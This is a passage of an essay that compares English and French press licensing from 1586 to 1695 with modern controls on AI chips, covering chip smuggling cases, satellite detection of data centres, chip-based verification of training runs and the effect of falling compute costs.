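Parliament changed the arrangement in 1662 with section 14 of the Licensing Act (British History Online text). Messengers of the king's chamber could search with a warrant from the king or a secretary of state. The master and wardens could still search but had to bring a constable. Searchers now had to know, or have "some probable reason" to suspect, that someone was printing, binding or stitching books in the building. They took offenders to a justice of the peace, who had to imprison them until trial.

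Peers did not want Stationers searching their houses. Deazley explains that an earlier bill failed in 1661 because the House of Commons refused to exempt peers from searches. The Commons gave way the following year, and under section 18 of the resulting act, nobody could search a peer's house without a special warrant from the king or a secretary of state.

The same section protected everyone outside the book trades, a much larger group. The Marprelate hosts were not peers, but this protection would have covered them because none was a printer or bookseller. If the Act had been in force in 1588, the wardens could not have entered Fawsley Hall or Wolston Priory on their own authority, even with a constable and good evidence. Section 18 also required a special warrant to search for books printed before 10 June 1662, so a bookseller's old stock was safe from routine searches.

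### L'Estrange and the Company's searchers

The new powers suited Roger L'Estrange, who replaced the newspaper editor John Birkenhead as Surveyor of the Press in August 1663. He acted under the secretaries of state, who could sign the warrants the wardens lacked. As Surveyor, he also licensed most books that the Act had not assigned to anyone else.

One night in October 1663, acting on a tip, L'Estrange went with a constable to John Twyn's printing house and knocked for some time before anyone let them in. The people inside had begun to break up the type, but the searchers found freshly printed sheets of the book for which Twyn was later condemned. Twyn's apprentice gave evidence against him. Without the tip, L'Estrange would have had no reason to search that house that night, and a raid the next day might have found much less.

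He remained Surveyor until 1688, and Deazley describes his relations with the Stationers during those years as fractious at best. His distrust had some basis. Barnard, in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain*, reports that Company officials impounded books to sell them on. A forbidden book could fetch a good price, and a searcher who had seized it had paid nothing for it, but selling it defeated the purpose of the seizure. Barnard also found that members of the trade helped one another evade authority, sometimes by dividing the printing of a pamphlet among several shops. A searcher might then find only a few harmless-looking pages of a libel.

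American export officers avoid one of L'Estrange's problems because they do not compete with the companies they inspect, but they have far more ground to cover. In early 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, through which much of the suspected smuggling passed.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

AI chips are less bulky than printing presses were. A server holding eight of Nvidia's H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and, when crated, looks like any other computer equipment. Nobody counts the chips that reach China without a licence, so researchers have to estimate the total from known cases.

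*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such an estimate starts from reported deals and adds an assumption about how many went unreported. The result depends mostly on that assumption, which is why the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom.

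The width of the range matters for policy. A developer would need roughly 29,000 H100s to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. If one buyer had collected every chip smuggled in 2024, and all were as fast as H100s, that buyer would have had about a third of such a cluster under the low estimate and enough for nearly five clusters under the median.

The *Financial Times* instead examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people who knew about the deals. It concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. Servers with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips were selling there for a little under $500,000, so $1 billion would have bought about 16,000 chips, a rate of some 65,000 a year. The $1 billion figure is a minimum because it covers only the sales that the reporters could trace. Nvidia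 has said that building data centres from smuggled products makes no economic sense, because it supports only authorised products.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved servers worth $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia. Ministers thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

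In August 2025, American prosecutors in California charged two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s, through a company founded soon after the 2022 controls. Part of the evidence came from an inspection in Singapore, where the company had declared a customer for one large order. The American export officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived and found that the customer did not exist at the address given.

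Two more cases followed that year. In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that included 400 A100s, and said the authorities had stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s. In December, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some of which they had only tried to export. The government had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. On the day of the department's announcement, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

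The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its founders. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of a scheme to supply China, and that at least $510 million worth had gone to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also alleged that the defendants had misled people sent to check that the servers were still in place. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

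If the New York allegations are true, a single scheme sent China about half as much in a few weeks as the *Financial Times* had traced to the whole country over three months. This suggests that the newspaper's figure is low, and that smuggling on this scale depends on large orders from established suppliers, much as the Marprelate tracts depended on a few rich hosts. Selling a thousand servers produces invoices and bank transfers, and the seller's employees know about the deal.

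The cases are a poor guide to the share of smugglers that officials catch. Prosecutors brought the Texas and New York cases long after many of the shipments, and a server already running in China is less useful to the authorities than one they have seized.

### How outsiders identify large data centres

Undeclared chips are easier to find once buyers have assembled thousands of them. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. A large data centre therefore needs a substantial power connection or its own generators, and rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof.

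Epoch AI, a research institute, uses these features in its *Frontier Data Centers* project, launched in November 2025. Its researchers combine satellite images with building permits and company statements. They count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and therefore roughly how much power its computers can use. At launch, Epoch thought the sites it covered held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Most of the rest was in places it had not yet examined, mostly ordinary businesses with no reason to hide.

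Campaigners have checked a company's account of its site in a similar way. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, obtained aerial photographs showing 35 gas turbines at the Memphis data centre where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its models. Thermal images suggested that 33 were running, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training or secret data centres. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three involve inspecting data centres, chip factories or developers. The last two depend on features of the chips, such as location checks.

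Intelligence agencies presumably use several of these together. In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government knew, and outsiders cannot test the claim. If it is true, the United States found the chips after DeepSeek had used them for the training that the export rules were supposed to prevent.

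### Checking what the chips are computing

A Stationers' warden who found a working press could read the sheets it was printing, but an inspector in a data centre can't tell what the machines are running by looking at them. The owner may also have good reasons to keep that secret.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a compact fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random and ask the developer to show that the fingerprints came from declared runs. They could repeat small parts of the training to check the developer's account.

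Random checks work because a large training run occupies many chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and inspectors check *n* chips, the chance that they find at least one of them is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and someone has used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. The fraction used, *f*, is then 0.01, and a check of 300 chips has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the run had used only ten chips, the same check would have about a 3 per cent chance. To reach 95 per cent, inspectors would have to examine more than 25,000 chips, over a quarter of the total.

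The calculation assumes that every relevant chip is on the register and that the fingerprints are genuine. Shavit therefore also wants governments to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number of unregistered ones. Similarly, a random check of known printing houses in 1588, however thorough, would have missed the press at Fawsley Hall, because the hall wasn't a known printing house.

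*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, so that one can fail without ruining the system. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify an agreement this way, but warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They study only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, so their conclusions do not extend to a few dozen chips in a warehouse or to training spread over many small sites.

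### Typewriters in Romania

Communist Romania tried to police typewriters, which were small, cheap and common. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950), an unevaluated intelligence report, concerns an order that owners of typewriters and copying machines register them with the militia, as the police were called. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government issued another decree, which took effect on 28 April 1983. According to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, all citizens had to register their typewriters with the police, and the stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-Communist leaflets.

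Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?* gives more detail but cites no source. By its account, an owner had to ask the police for permission to keep a typewriter and, if they agreed, give them a sample of its letters and numbers. The police could refuse anyone with a criminal record or anyone they considered a danger to the state. Owners could not lend a machine for use outside their homes, and had to report a theft within 24 hours. An owner who lost his licence had ten days to sell the machine to a state shop.

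The sample was the most useful part, because no two typewriters print exactly alike once their letters have worn or shifted. The police could in principle compare a leaflet with their files and identify the machine. Czechoslovak State Security tried to identify the typists of forbidden literature by the shapes and defects of the typed letters, according to the Museum of Czech Literature's *Věra Jirousová’s Remington typewriter*. The method fails if the owner alters the letters. Romania therefore made owners take their typewriters to the police station every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys, according to an account of life under Ceaușescu in the online archive of RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University.

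A register covers only the machines that people bring in. Ion Bugan typed leaflets against Ceaușescu on an unregistered typewriter, which his daughter Carmen remembers him burying in the back garden (The World, *How one writer retraced her roots through Romania's secret police records*, 2014). Carmen Bugan's *Burying the Typewriter* dates the start of the family's troubles to 10 March 1983, the day he left to protest against the government and the secret police came to the house. They came because of his protest, seven weeks before the new decree took effect, so his case doesn't test that decree, but it does show that someone could keep an unregistered typewriter in a country that already treated such machines as contraband.

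The police later put microphones in the family's apartment. Carmen Bugan obtained the police files on her family, which filled more than 4,500 pages and recorded meals, quarrels and dreams. A government could not put that much effort into watching everyone who owned a typewriter.

Underground publishing remained weaker in Romania than in other communist countries. Radio Romania International attributes this to Ceaușescu's political police, whom it considers the most repressive in the region, and mentions typewriter registration as one of their tools. The effect of registration is hard to separate from that of microphones and informers. If people had not feared the police, many more would probably have left their typewriters unregistered.

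### At what size a cluster is easier to find than a press

The 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon announced would draw about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, excluding cooling. The table applies that rate to clusters of different sizes and assumes that each chip completes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second.

| Chips | Power before cooling | Similar demand for electricity | Training compute in 100 days |
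|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | Three home car chargers | 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | A large office building | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 29,000 | 36 megawatts | About 30,000 American homes | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

A cluster of 29,000 chips is much easier to find than a hand press. It needs a large building and a power supply planned well in advance. It also has to run for months, while Twyn's press needed only a few nights, so an investigator who misses the cluster in one satellite image can look again.

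Sixteen chips are harder to find than a press. They fit in two servers and, unlike a press, need no paper, and no crew once installed. Their fans make noise, but so do those of other computers. A press owner also had to distribute his pamphlets, which gave officials something to trace, whereas a model can stay on the machine that trained it.

The change probably comes between a few hundred and a few thousand chips. A thousand chips use as much electricity as many ordinary businesses, so investigators could seldom find them from power bills alone. They would need sales records or an informant, which is how the authorities learned about most of the Marprelate operation. A thousand H100s would have cost about $30 million in 2025, and few people can spend that much on computers without a supplier, a bank and several employees knowing.

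The legal thresholds fall on both sides of this range. California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP applies to training runs that would usually require a cluster visible from outside. A run at the main European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would take about 2,900 chips 100 days and draw 3.6 megawatts, and an outsider could easily mistake the site for some other business. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is far below what satellites or electricity companies would detect, so governments would have to enforce it through chip sales records and people who knew where the chips had gone.

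## Whether the limits on printing held, and what ended them

The Star Chamber and Parliament limited printing in England to keep the trade small, so that fewer forbidden books would appear. London's trade stayed small for long periods, but forbidden books appeared anyway, and government-approved printers produced many of them.

### London's printers and presses, 1582 to 1724

No one counted London's printing trade regularly, and the occasional counts did not all measure the same thing. A printing house might have one press or six, and "printers" might mean the masters or everyone who worked for them.

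| Date | Printing houses | Presses | Workers | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1582 | 22 | – | – | None |
| May 1583 | 23 | 53 | – | None |
| May 1615 | – | – | – | 19, set by the Stationers' Company |
| 1637, before the decree | About 25 | – | – | No new presses (decree of 1586) |
| 1649–50 | Up to 58 | – | – | No fixed number |
| 1663 | About 60 | – | 160 apprentices, plus journeymen | 20, once enough masters had died |
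| 1666 | – | – | 140 | As in 1663 |
| July 1668 | 26, plus 3 printers facing indictment | 65 | 150 workmen, 23 apprentices | As in 1663 |
| 1724 | 75 | – | – | None |

The figure for 1582 is Christopher Barker's, and the next comes from a survey a few months later. The Victoria County History reports that an order in 1615 limited the City to nineteen presses. London had 53 presses in 1583, so nineteen is more likely to be the number of printing houses.

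Plomer (1900), in *A Short History of English Printing, 1476-1898*, names five printers whom the Star Chamber left off its list of twenty in 1637. At least one man on the list was new, so London had about 25 ordinary printing houses before the decree, only a few more than in 1583, although its population had more than doubled.

In 1649 the Council of State, which governed England after the execution of Charles I, made printers give bonds against printing seditious books. Sixty-seven people signed, but five of them worked in Oxford, Cambridge or York, two were type founders, and Plomer doubts that two more had presses. Some of the remaining 58 were probably booksellers, such as the music publisher John Playford. Plomer thinks the list also missed some printers, so the true number could be higher or lower than 58.

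L'Estrange's *Considerations and proposals in order to the regulation of the press* (1663) put the number of London printers at sixty. A high figure helped his argument for reducing the number to twenty, but sixty is consistent with the list of 1649.

The printer Samuel Negus counted 75 printing houses in London in 1724 and sorted their owners by religion and politics. That was more than three times the number in 1583, but the city's population had grown about fourfold, to roughly 600,000, so it had no more printing houses per person than before.

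### The surveys of July 1668

Two lists from July 1668, which Plomer prints in full, are the best test of the limit on master printers. By then plague and fire had already caused much of the reduction the government wanted. L'Estrange reported in October 1665 that eighty printers had died of plague, a number that must include workmen. The Great Fire of 1666 put eight more masters out of business.

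The list of 24 July names twenty ordinary master printers, the number Parliament wanted. It also names the exempt royal printers, four widows who were running printing houses, and John Streater, whom Parliament had exempted by name in 1662. It lists only four men as having set up in business illegally since the Act. In six years, then, few newcomers had openly defied the ban, although the list could not include anyone still hidden.

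The second list, dated 29 July, gives the presses and workers in each house. The ordinary masters and widows on it had 45 presses in 21 houses, well within the range the law would have allowed twenty masters. The exempt printers had another 18 presses, more than a quarter of the total.

Some printers went over their limits. James Flesher had five presses, two more than the usual maximum. Six other ordinary houses had three, which was lawful only if the owner had held high office in the Stationers' Company.

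The number of presses in a house is a poor measure of how much it could print. Streater had five presses but only two pressmen, enough to work one press at the usual speed. Thomas Leach had one workman and a single press, which belonged to someone else. Taking away some of Streater's presses would have left his output unchanged, but hiring a few more men could have multiplied it.

Officials also struggled to shut down printers they had already identified. According to the survey, John Darby and two others were to be indicted at the next session. Plomer could not establish whether the prosecutions went ahead, but Darby worked for many more years and printed Andrew Marvell's *The Rehearsal Transpros'd*, which greatly annoyed the government. Plomer says new men kept setting up presses every year.

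He also thought the Act had lapsed after the Fire. Deazley dates the lapse to 1679, and the plan to indict three printers for breaking the Act supports Deazley's date.

### Forbidden books from approved printers

A limit on the number of printers works only if the remaining printers obey the licensing rules. In 1626 the High Commission investigated an unlicensed book about Henry III by the antiquary Sir Robert Cotton. The bookseller said that John Okes had printed five sheets of it and that Bernard Alsop and Thomas Fawcett had printed the sixth. All three worked in established London houses. Alsop had bought the manuscript from a second-hand bookseller for a shilling. Eleven years later he was one of the twenty masters on the Star Chamber's list.

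The exempt printers were no more reliable. When the bookseller Michael Sparke was arrested in 1629, he refused to name everyone who had printed a book for him by the Puritan lawyer William Prynne. One of the printers was William Turner, a printer to Oxford University. Turner confessed to printing several other unlicensed books as well, but kept his post until 1640. Sparke argued that the decree of 1586 violated Magna Carta.

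In 1637 the judges excluded four of the worst offenders of the previous decade, including Nicholas Okes, from the list of twenty. All four petitioned Archbishop Laud unsuccessfully for a place. Yet Plomer found that Richard Oulton and Nicholas's son John, neither of whom was on the list, printed many of the plays published between 1638 and 1640. Officials may have let them fill vacancies. If not, the limit was failing within three years, in a branch of printing that was easy to observe.

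Governments sometimes tried to win printers over. In 1649 William Dugard, the headmaster of Merchant Taylors' School, printed royalist books at the school. The Council of State seized his presses and had him dismissed. A member of the Council then persuaded him to change sides, and he got his presses back. He printed John Milton's defence of the new republic for the Council, but later printed a catechism that the Council ordered burnt.

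The profits help explain why printers and booksellers took the risk. After the Act of Uniformity of 1662 forced many Puritan ministers out of the Church of England, booksellers sold collections of their farewell sermons. L'Estrange estimated that twelve printings of 1,000 copies each had made £3,300 after the cost of paper and printing, or about £275 a printing. He wanted to take the money as a fine, so he had a reason to overestimate, but even half that sum would have tempted a printer who could barely feed his family.

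Quakers printed on a much larger scale. *The First Century of Quaker Printers* estimates more than 6,000 publications on their behalf in the second half of the seventeenth century, an average of over 120 a year. The Licensing Act was not in force for some of those years, and many of the works were short pamphlets. But bishops had good reason to refuse licences to a sect that rejected bishops, so Quakers probably could not have published so much if the Act had worked as Parliament intended.

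### The Stationers' conflict of interest

The Stationers' Company was supposed to limit the number of printers, but booksellers had come to dominate it, and they paid less for printing when more printers competed for their work.

Soon after the Restoration, eleven leading London printers petitioned for a company of their own. They said that the Stationers had admitted far more printers than the trade needed, to make printing cheaper, and that seditious books were the result. The Society of Printers' *A Brief Discourse Concerning Printing and Printers* (1663) repeated the charge. It claimed that even a minor bookseller would threaten to open his own printing house if a printer argued about prices. The Stationers' Company had already opened one with its members' money.

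The pamphlet also explains why searches failed. Booksellers did not understand printing well enough to inspect a workshop, so they took printers with them. Those printers did not want to find anything, because the Stationers would get the credit and use it to ask for new privileges. A printer hired as a searcher could also take bribes or warn his friends.

The petitioners wanted power for themselves, and L'Estrange replied that a company of printers would abuse it as much as the booksellers had. But he agreed that the booksellers' wish for cheap printing was largely responsible for the number of presses. L'Estrange and the printers rarely agreed on anything, so their agreement here makes this the most convincing explanation for the growth of the trade between 1640 and 1662, apart from the war.

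### How historians judge the controls

Older histories tend to describe royal control of printing as effective. Fredrick Siebert's *Freedom of the Press in England 1476–1776* (1952) presents that control as strong under the Tudors and gradually declining in the seventeenth century. The Marxist historian Christopher Hill and the literary scholar Annabel Patterson emphasised how censorship affected what people dared to write.

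The public punishments of the 1630s would have made anyone who saw them think carefully before publishing a book against the bishops. In 1632 William Prynne published a book against stage plays, and the Star Chamber took a passage about women at plays as an insult to the queen. An official licenser had approved the book, though he later said that somebody had altered it. The court still fined Prynne heavily, had his ears cropped and sentenced him to life in prison. In 1637 it fined him another £5,000 for a pamphlet and had the rest of his ears cut off and his face branded in the pillory.

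In his *Introduction* to the Cambridge history of these years, Barnard calls censorship inconsistent, opportunistic and "usually ineffective", and rejects the idea that it was close to totalitarian by the 1630s. He thinks people could express political and religious beliefs fairly freely. He cites D. F. McKenzie, Sheila Lambert and Cyndia Clegg, among others, for this view.

Lambert and Clegg also question whether the rules were mainly about censorship. *The printers and press control in the 1630s* (Clegg, 2009) reports that historians still dispute the origin and purpose of the 1637 decree. Clegg attributes much of it to economic and regulatory changes within the Stationers' Company, and some of it to the arrival of printed news, which needed more supervision. If she is right, the decree could have succeeded in settling the trade's quarrels even though Prynne continued to publish.

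The two groups are partly measuring different things. Barnard judges the controls mostly by the books that appeared despite them, while Patterson was interested in the books that authors changed or never wrote, which leave few traces. Barnard does accept that there was some self-censorship, and that authors used fables and historical parallels to say things indirectly.

The sceptics have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether limiting the number of presses reduced forbidden printing. Known printers produced Cotton's book, Prynne's books and many of the seditious works of the 1660s, and a limit on numbers did not stop them. Fear of losing an ear may well have silenced some authors, but the government could punish people after they published however many presses there were.

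The limit may have made punishment easier. Sir John Lambe, a church judge who worked for Laud, kept notes on each of the twenty masters, and he could not have done that as well for sixty. The authorities could also compare printed pages with the equipment in a few shops. While investigating one of Prynne's tracts in 1635, they heard about a decorated letter C that looked like a pope's head one way up and like an army the other. No other London printer was thought to have a letter like it. Three men lost their places as master printers for that tract and other books.

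### 1641: the court disappears

The Star Chamber's limit on master printers ended because Parliament abolished the court, along with the High Commission, in the summer of 1641. MPs acted because both courts had become instruments of Charles I's rule without Parliament, not because they wanted to free the printing trade. The treatment of Prynne had helped to discredit both courts.

The number of printers then grew as civil war created a huge demand for news, and newsbooks appeared at least once a week. Plomer estimated that London soon had three times as many printers as the decree of 1637 had allowed. Only three of the twenty master printers of 1637 were still in business in 1649, although relatives had taken over from three others.

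The historian Edward Arber thought Parliament had deliberately removed the restrictions. Plomer disagreed, and he was probably right, because Parliament reintroduced licensing in 1643, as soon as it had time. It could not control London's printers while it was fighting the king, and it needed some of them to answer royalist propaganda.

A government with sixty printing houses to watch could still control part of what they produced. The publisher Gale notes in its history of the period's press that only two licensed newspapers appeared in the later 1650s. Oliver Cromwell's orders remained in force until just before the monarchy returned, and he achieved this control without reducing the number of printing houses to twenty. Newspapers were easier to suppress than pamphlets because they had to appear regularly and readers had to know where to buy them.

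### 1679: a lapse during a political crisis

The Licensing Act lapsed for the first time in 1679 because of a quarrel over the succession. In 1678 Titus Oates, a disgraced clergyman, had invented a Catholic plot to kill Charles II. Many MPs believed him, and the new House of Commons introduced a bill to exclude the king's Catholic brother, James, from the throne. Charles ended the session in May 1679 to stop the bill. The Act was due to expire at the end of that session, and Parliament had not renewed it.

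The opposition in the Commons had little reason to help preserve licensing, because the licensers answered to the king's ministers and the bishops, and the opposition wanted to publish attacks on both. Licensing could end without either side believing that presses had become too numerous to control.

Charles did not accept that the press was now free. In May 1680, as Deazley notes, he issued a proclamation suppressing all unlicensed newsbooks. His government also prosecuted authors and publishers for seditious libel, the crime of publishing something likely to bring the government into contempt. When James became king in 1685, his first Parliament, which was full of his supporters, evidently still thought the Act useful despite the spread of presses, and revived it for seven years.

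The Stationers' Company was still looking for illegal presses after the revival. Its file *Documents relating to printing presses and their number*, from 1686 to 1688, includes an undated list of presses it had seized. Seizures are evidence that the law was being broken and enforced, but they do not show what proportion of illegal presses the searchers found.

### 1695: the Commons refuse to renew

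Parliament renewed the Act for a short period in 1693. In January 1695, a Commons committee recommended renewing it again, together with other laws that were about to expire. The House rejected the Act's renewal on 11 February without a formal vote. The Lords put the Act back into the bill, but after the Commons sent them a list of objections, they agreed on 18 April to leave it out.

Edward Clarke, the MP for Taunton, presented those objections to the Commons. His close friend, the philosopher John Locke, had been complaining to him about the Act since 1693. Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he was angrier about the Stationers' monopoly on Latin classics. He said scholars had to pay too much for editions full of mistakes, and called the Company's members "dull wretches". He also thought it absurd that anyone could own the right to print an author who had died before printing existed.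 For living authors, he suggested rights that would end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

Deazley finds many of the same complaints in the Commons' objections, which dealt mostly with the restraint of trade, the Company's abuse of its position and its hold on classical authors. The Commons mentioned that a new licenser might be oppressive, but they did not make a general case for free speech. They also expected the common law to deal with treasonable and seditious authors.

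One of the Commons' first objections to the Act was that it "in no wise answered the end for which it was made". This is the best evidence that evasion helped to end the system. But the Commons had many other complaints, and saying that a law has failed makes it easier to abolish a law one dislikes. They did not blame the Act's failure on presses becoming cheaper or suddenly more numerous.

The decision was also less final than it looks now. Supporters of regulation introduced several more bills over the next ten years, but none passed. Ministers relied instead on prosecutions and, from 1712, stamp duties. The legal historian Philip Hamburger argues that judges developed seditious libel into the government's main weapon against the press largely because licensing was no longer available.

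### Presses outside London

The timing of provincial printing helps test the claim that presses spread before the law collapsed. The Star Chamber's decrees allowed presses outside London only in Oxford and Cambridge. Parliament added York in 1662.

Several other towns had printing before 1695, but usually only briefly and often on behalf of the government. Robert Barker, the King's Printer, followed Charles I to Newcastle in 1639 and was later in York and Bristol. Stephen Bulkeley printed in York from 1642, then in Newcastle and Gateshead, and returned to York after the Restoration. Exeter had a press in 1645, and another in 1688 that printed news of William of Orange's invasion. These presses appeared where war or revolution had suspended the ordinary rules.

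Plomer says the number of provincial presses in the last quarter of the century proves that the Act was a dead letter, but his own examples do not support this well. For the years between the Restoration and 1695, he lists the lawful presses at York and the universities, Bulkeley's press in the north-east, and the Exeter press of 1688. There may have been others, since he relied on research by W. H. Allnutt, who suspected that some presses had started earlier than he could prove. But even several more would not amount to a general spread of printing.

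The change after the lapse is much clearer. Bristol had a press in 1695, Plymouth and Shrewsbury in 1696, and Exeter again in 1698. Norwich followed in 1701 and soon had a weekly newspaper. Printers went first to the larger towns and then to smaller ones. By 1750 Quakers had used printers or booksellers in nearly twenty places outside London. The law had evidently kept some of the demand for printing from being met.

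A ban could last for decades where there was only one press to suppress. Virginia's authorities closed a press that began work in 1682, and Plomer reports that they allowed no more printing in the colony until 1729. Virginia had few towns and had to bring skilled printers and type across the Atlantic. Virginians could still read books from England, so the ban restricted local printing more than reading.

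### What a press cost

Cheaper or faster presses do not seem to have undermined the law before 1695. The design of the wooden press changed little from the sixteenth century to the end of the eighteenth. Makers improved the screw and the moving parts, but two men still worked it by hand at about the same speed. The first major change was Lord Stanhope's iron press of about 1800, which could print a larger area with one pull but cost considerably more than a wooden press. Steam-powered printing, which did greatly increase the number of sheets printed per hour, came only in the 1810s.

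Price records are scattered, and McKenzie (2002), in *Printing and publishing 1557–1700*, wrote that the London trade still had no satisfactory economic model. The surviving sums usually cover a whole printing house, and type was a large part of the cost. When Thomas Snodham died around 1625, his presses, worn type and ornaments sold for £165. In 1639 some gentlemen of Amsterdam gave £49 towards a press and type for Harvard College. William Bowyer raised £2,539 to start again after a fire in 1712, though he had lost valuable stocks of books as well as equipment.

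These figures are not comparable enough to establish a trend, and they do not show a fall. They suggest that money had never been a great obstacle. By L'Estrange's estimate, the profit on a single printing of the farewell sermons would have bought everything in Snodham's printing house, with £110 left over. The £300 bond that the Star Chamber required from each master was nearly twice the value of Snodham's equipment.

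A modest business could therefore afford a press in the 1620s, when London had about as many printing houses as in 1583. The number stayed low because of the law and the limited market for English books, and rose when war weakened the law and expanded the market.

### The French quota

France used the same kind of press and kept its limit for much longer. In 1686 Louis XIV's government fixed the number of printing houses in Paris at 36, about half as many as in the middle of the century. The crown also set quotas for provincial towns from 1704 and reduced many of them in 1739. A new printer had to wait for a vacancy and obtain royal approval, and the sons and widows of printers had an advantage.

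The Paris quota lasted until the Revolution of 1789, almost a century after the English Parliament gave up its own. Within a decade, the number of printers in the city had multiplied. Napoleon restored a limit in 1810, setting it at 60 printers for Paris and soon afterwards raising it to 80. French printers needed a government licence until 1870.

French governments had several advantages over English ones. The king did not have to ask a parliament to renew the law every few years. From the middle of the eighteenth century, specialised police inspectors watched the book trade, so the government depended less on the printers' own guild. The 36 owners in Paris also knew that a place on the list was valuable and that the king could take it away.

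Licensed printers did not always obey. In 1759 the government withdrew permission for the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work edited by Denis Diderot. Its main publisher, André Le Breton, was a licensed printer with one of the largest workshops in Paris, and he still printed the remaining ten volumes of text there. They appeared in 1765 with a title page that falsely gave Neuchâtel, Switzerland, as the place of publication. Some officials knew about the printing and did not interfere.

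Secret presses survived too. In 1728 the Jansenists, a Catholic movement that both the king and the pope opposed, started a newspaper, the *Nouvelles ecclésiastiques*, which came out every week in the most heavily policed city in France. The police arrested many of the people who produced and distributed it but could not stop it.

The quota's greatest weakness was that it applied only inside the kingdom. Printers in the Dutch Republic, Switzerland and the papal territory of Avignon produced French books for smugglers to carry in. The historian Robert Darnton reconstructed much of this trade from the papers of one Swiss publisher. Because the quota restricted French printers without reducing demand for books, it sent business abroad. Officials responded by quietly tolerating many books they could not formally approve, so that French printers would at least get the work.

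England had less trouble of this kind, because few people outside Britain read English and foreign printers had no large home market for English books, though they still found some worth printing. Barnard reports that Dutch printers could undercut English ones on English Bibles. Opponents of the bishops also had books printed abroad, including two by the physician John Bastwick in 1633.

The French quota achieved its narrower aim, and for a hundred years Paris had a small number of large, dependent printing houses. But it did not keep the works of Voltaire and Rousseau from French readers, who could buy them if they knew a bookseller willing to take the risk.

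### More presses as a cause or a consequence

The French case is the strongest evidence against the idea that the spread of presses was bound to destroy print control. Printers in England and France had much the same equipment, and any difference in its cost between London and Paris cannot explain why the controls ended ninety-four years apart. The two countries differed in how they were governed and in who gained from the restrictions.

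The order of events in England supports the same conclusion. London had only a few more printing houses in 1637 than in 1583, and the number more than doubled only after the Star Chamber was abolished. Most provincial towns got their first permanent press after 1695, again after the law had failed.

This argument is weakest for the period from 1668 to 1695, for which the table has no figures. Lists of master printers survive from about 1686 and from 1693, and Plomer's remark about new men setting up every year suggests some growth. If London had fifty or sixty printing houses again by the early 1690s, the increase would have come over a period when the Act was mostly in force. The wardens would have had more shops to search, and the Commons would have had better grounds for saying the Act had failed.

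But evasion alone cannot explain why the Licensing Act ended in 1695, because evasion was not new. The Star Chamber admitted in 1637 that its earlier decrees were defective, and it issued a stricter one. Parliament responded to the pamphlets of the civil war with new ordinances, and to those of the early 1660s with the Licensing Act. In 1695 the Commons again heard that the law was not working, but this time they let it lapse, because many of them had come to believe it served the interests of the Stationers' Company.

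## How falling compute costs spread AI capabilities

English presses did not become noticeably cheaper before licensing ended in 1695, so the end of licensing cannot show what happens to a control when the restricted equipment becomes much cheaper. AI is a better test. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image-recognition model to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

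Many people conclude from figures like these that controls on chips cannot last. Their argument has four steps:

1. Chips give more computation per dollar each year.
2. Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given result.
3. The cost of any fixed capability therefore falls, and more people can afford it.
4. Control of chips therefore stops giving a government control of that capability.

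The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) uses a version of this argument to call for more spending on defence. It argues that export controls may slow competitors but cannot keep up with a technology so cheap to copy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

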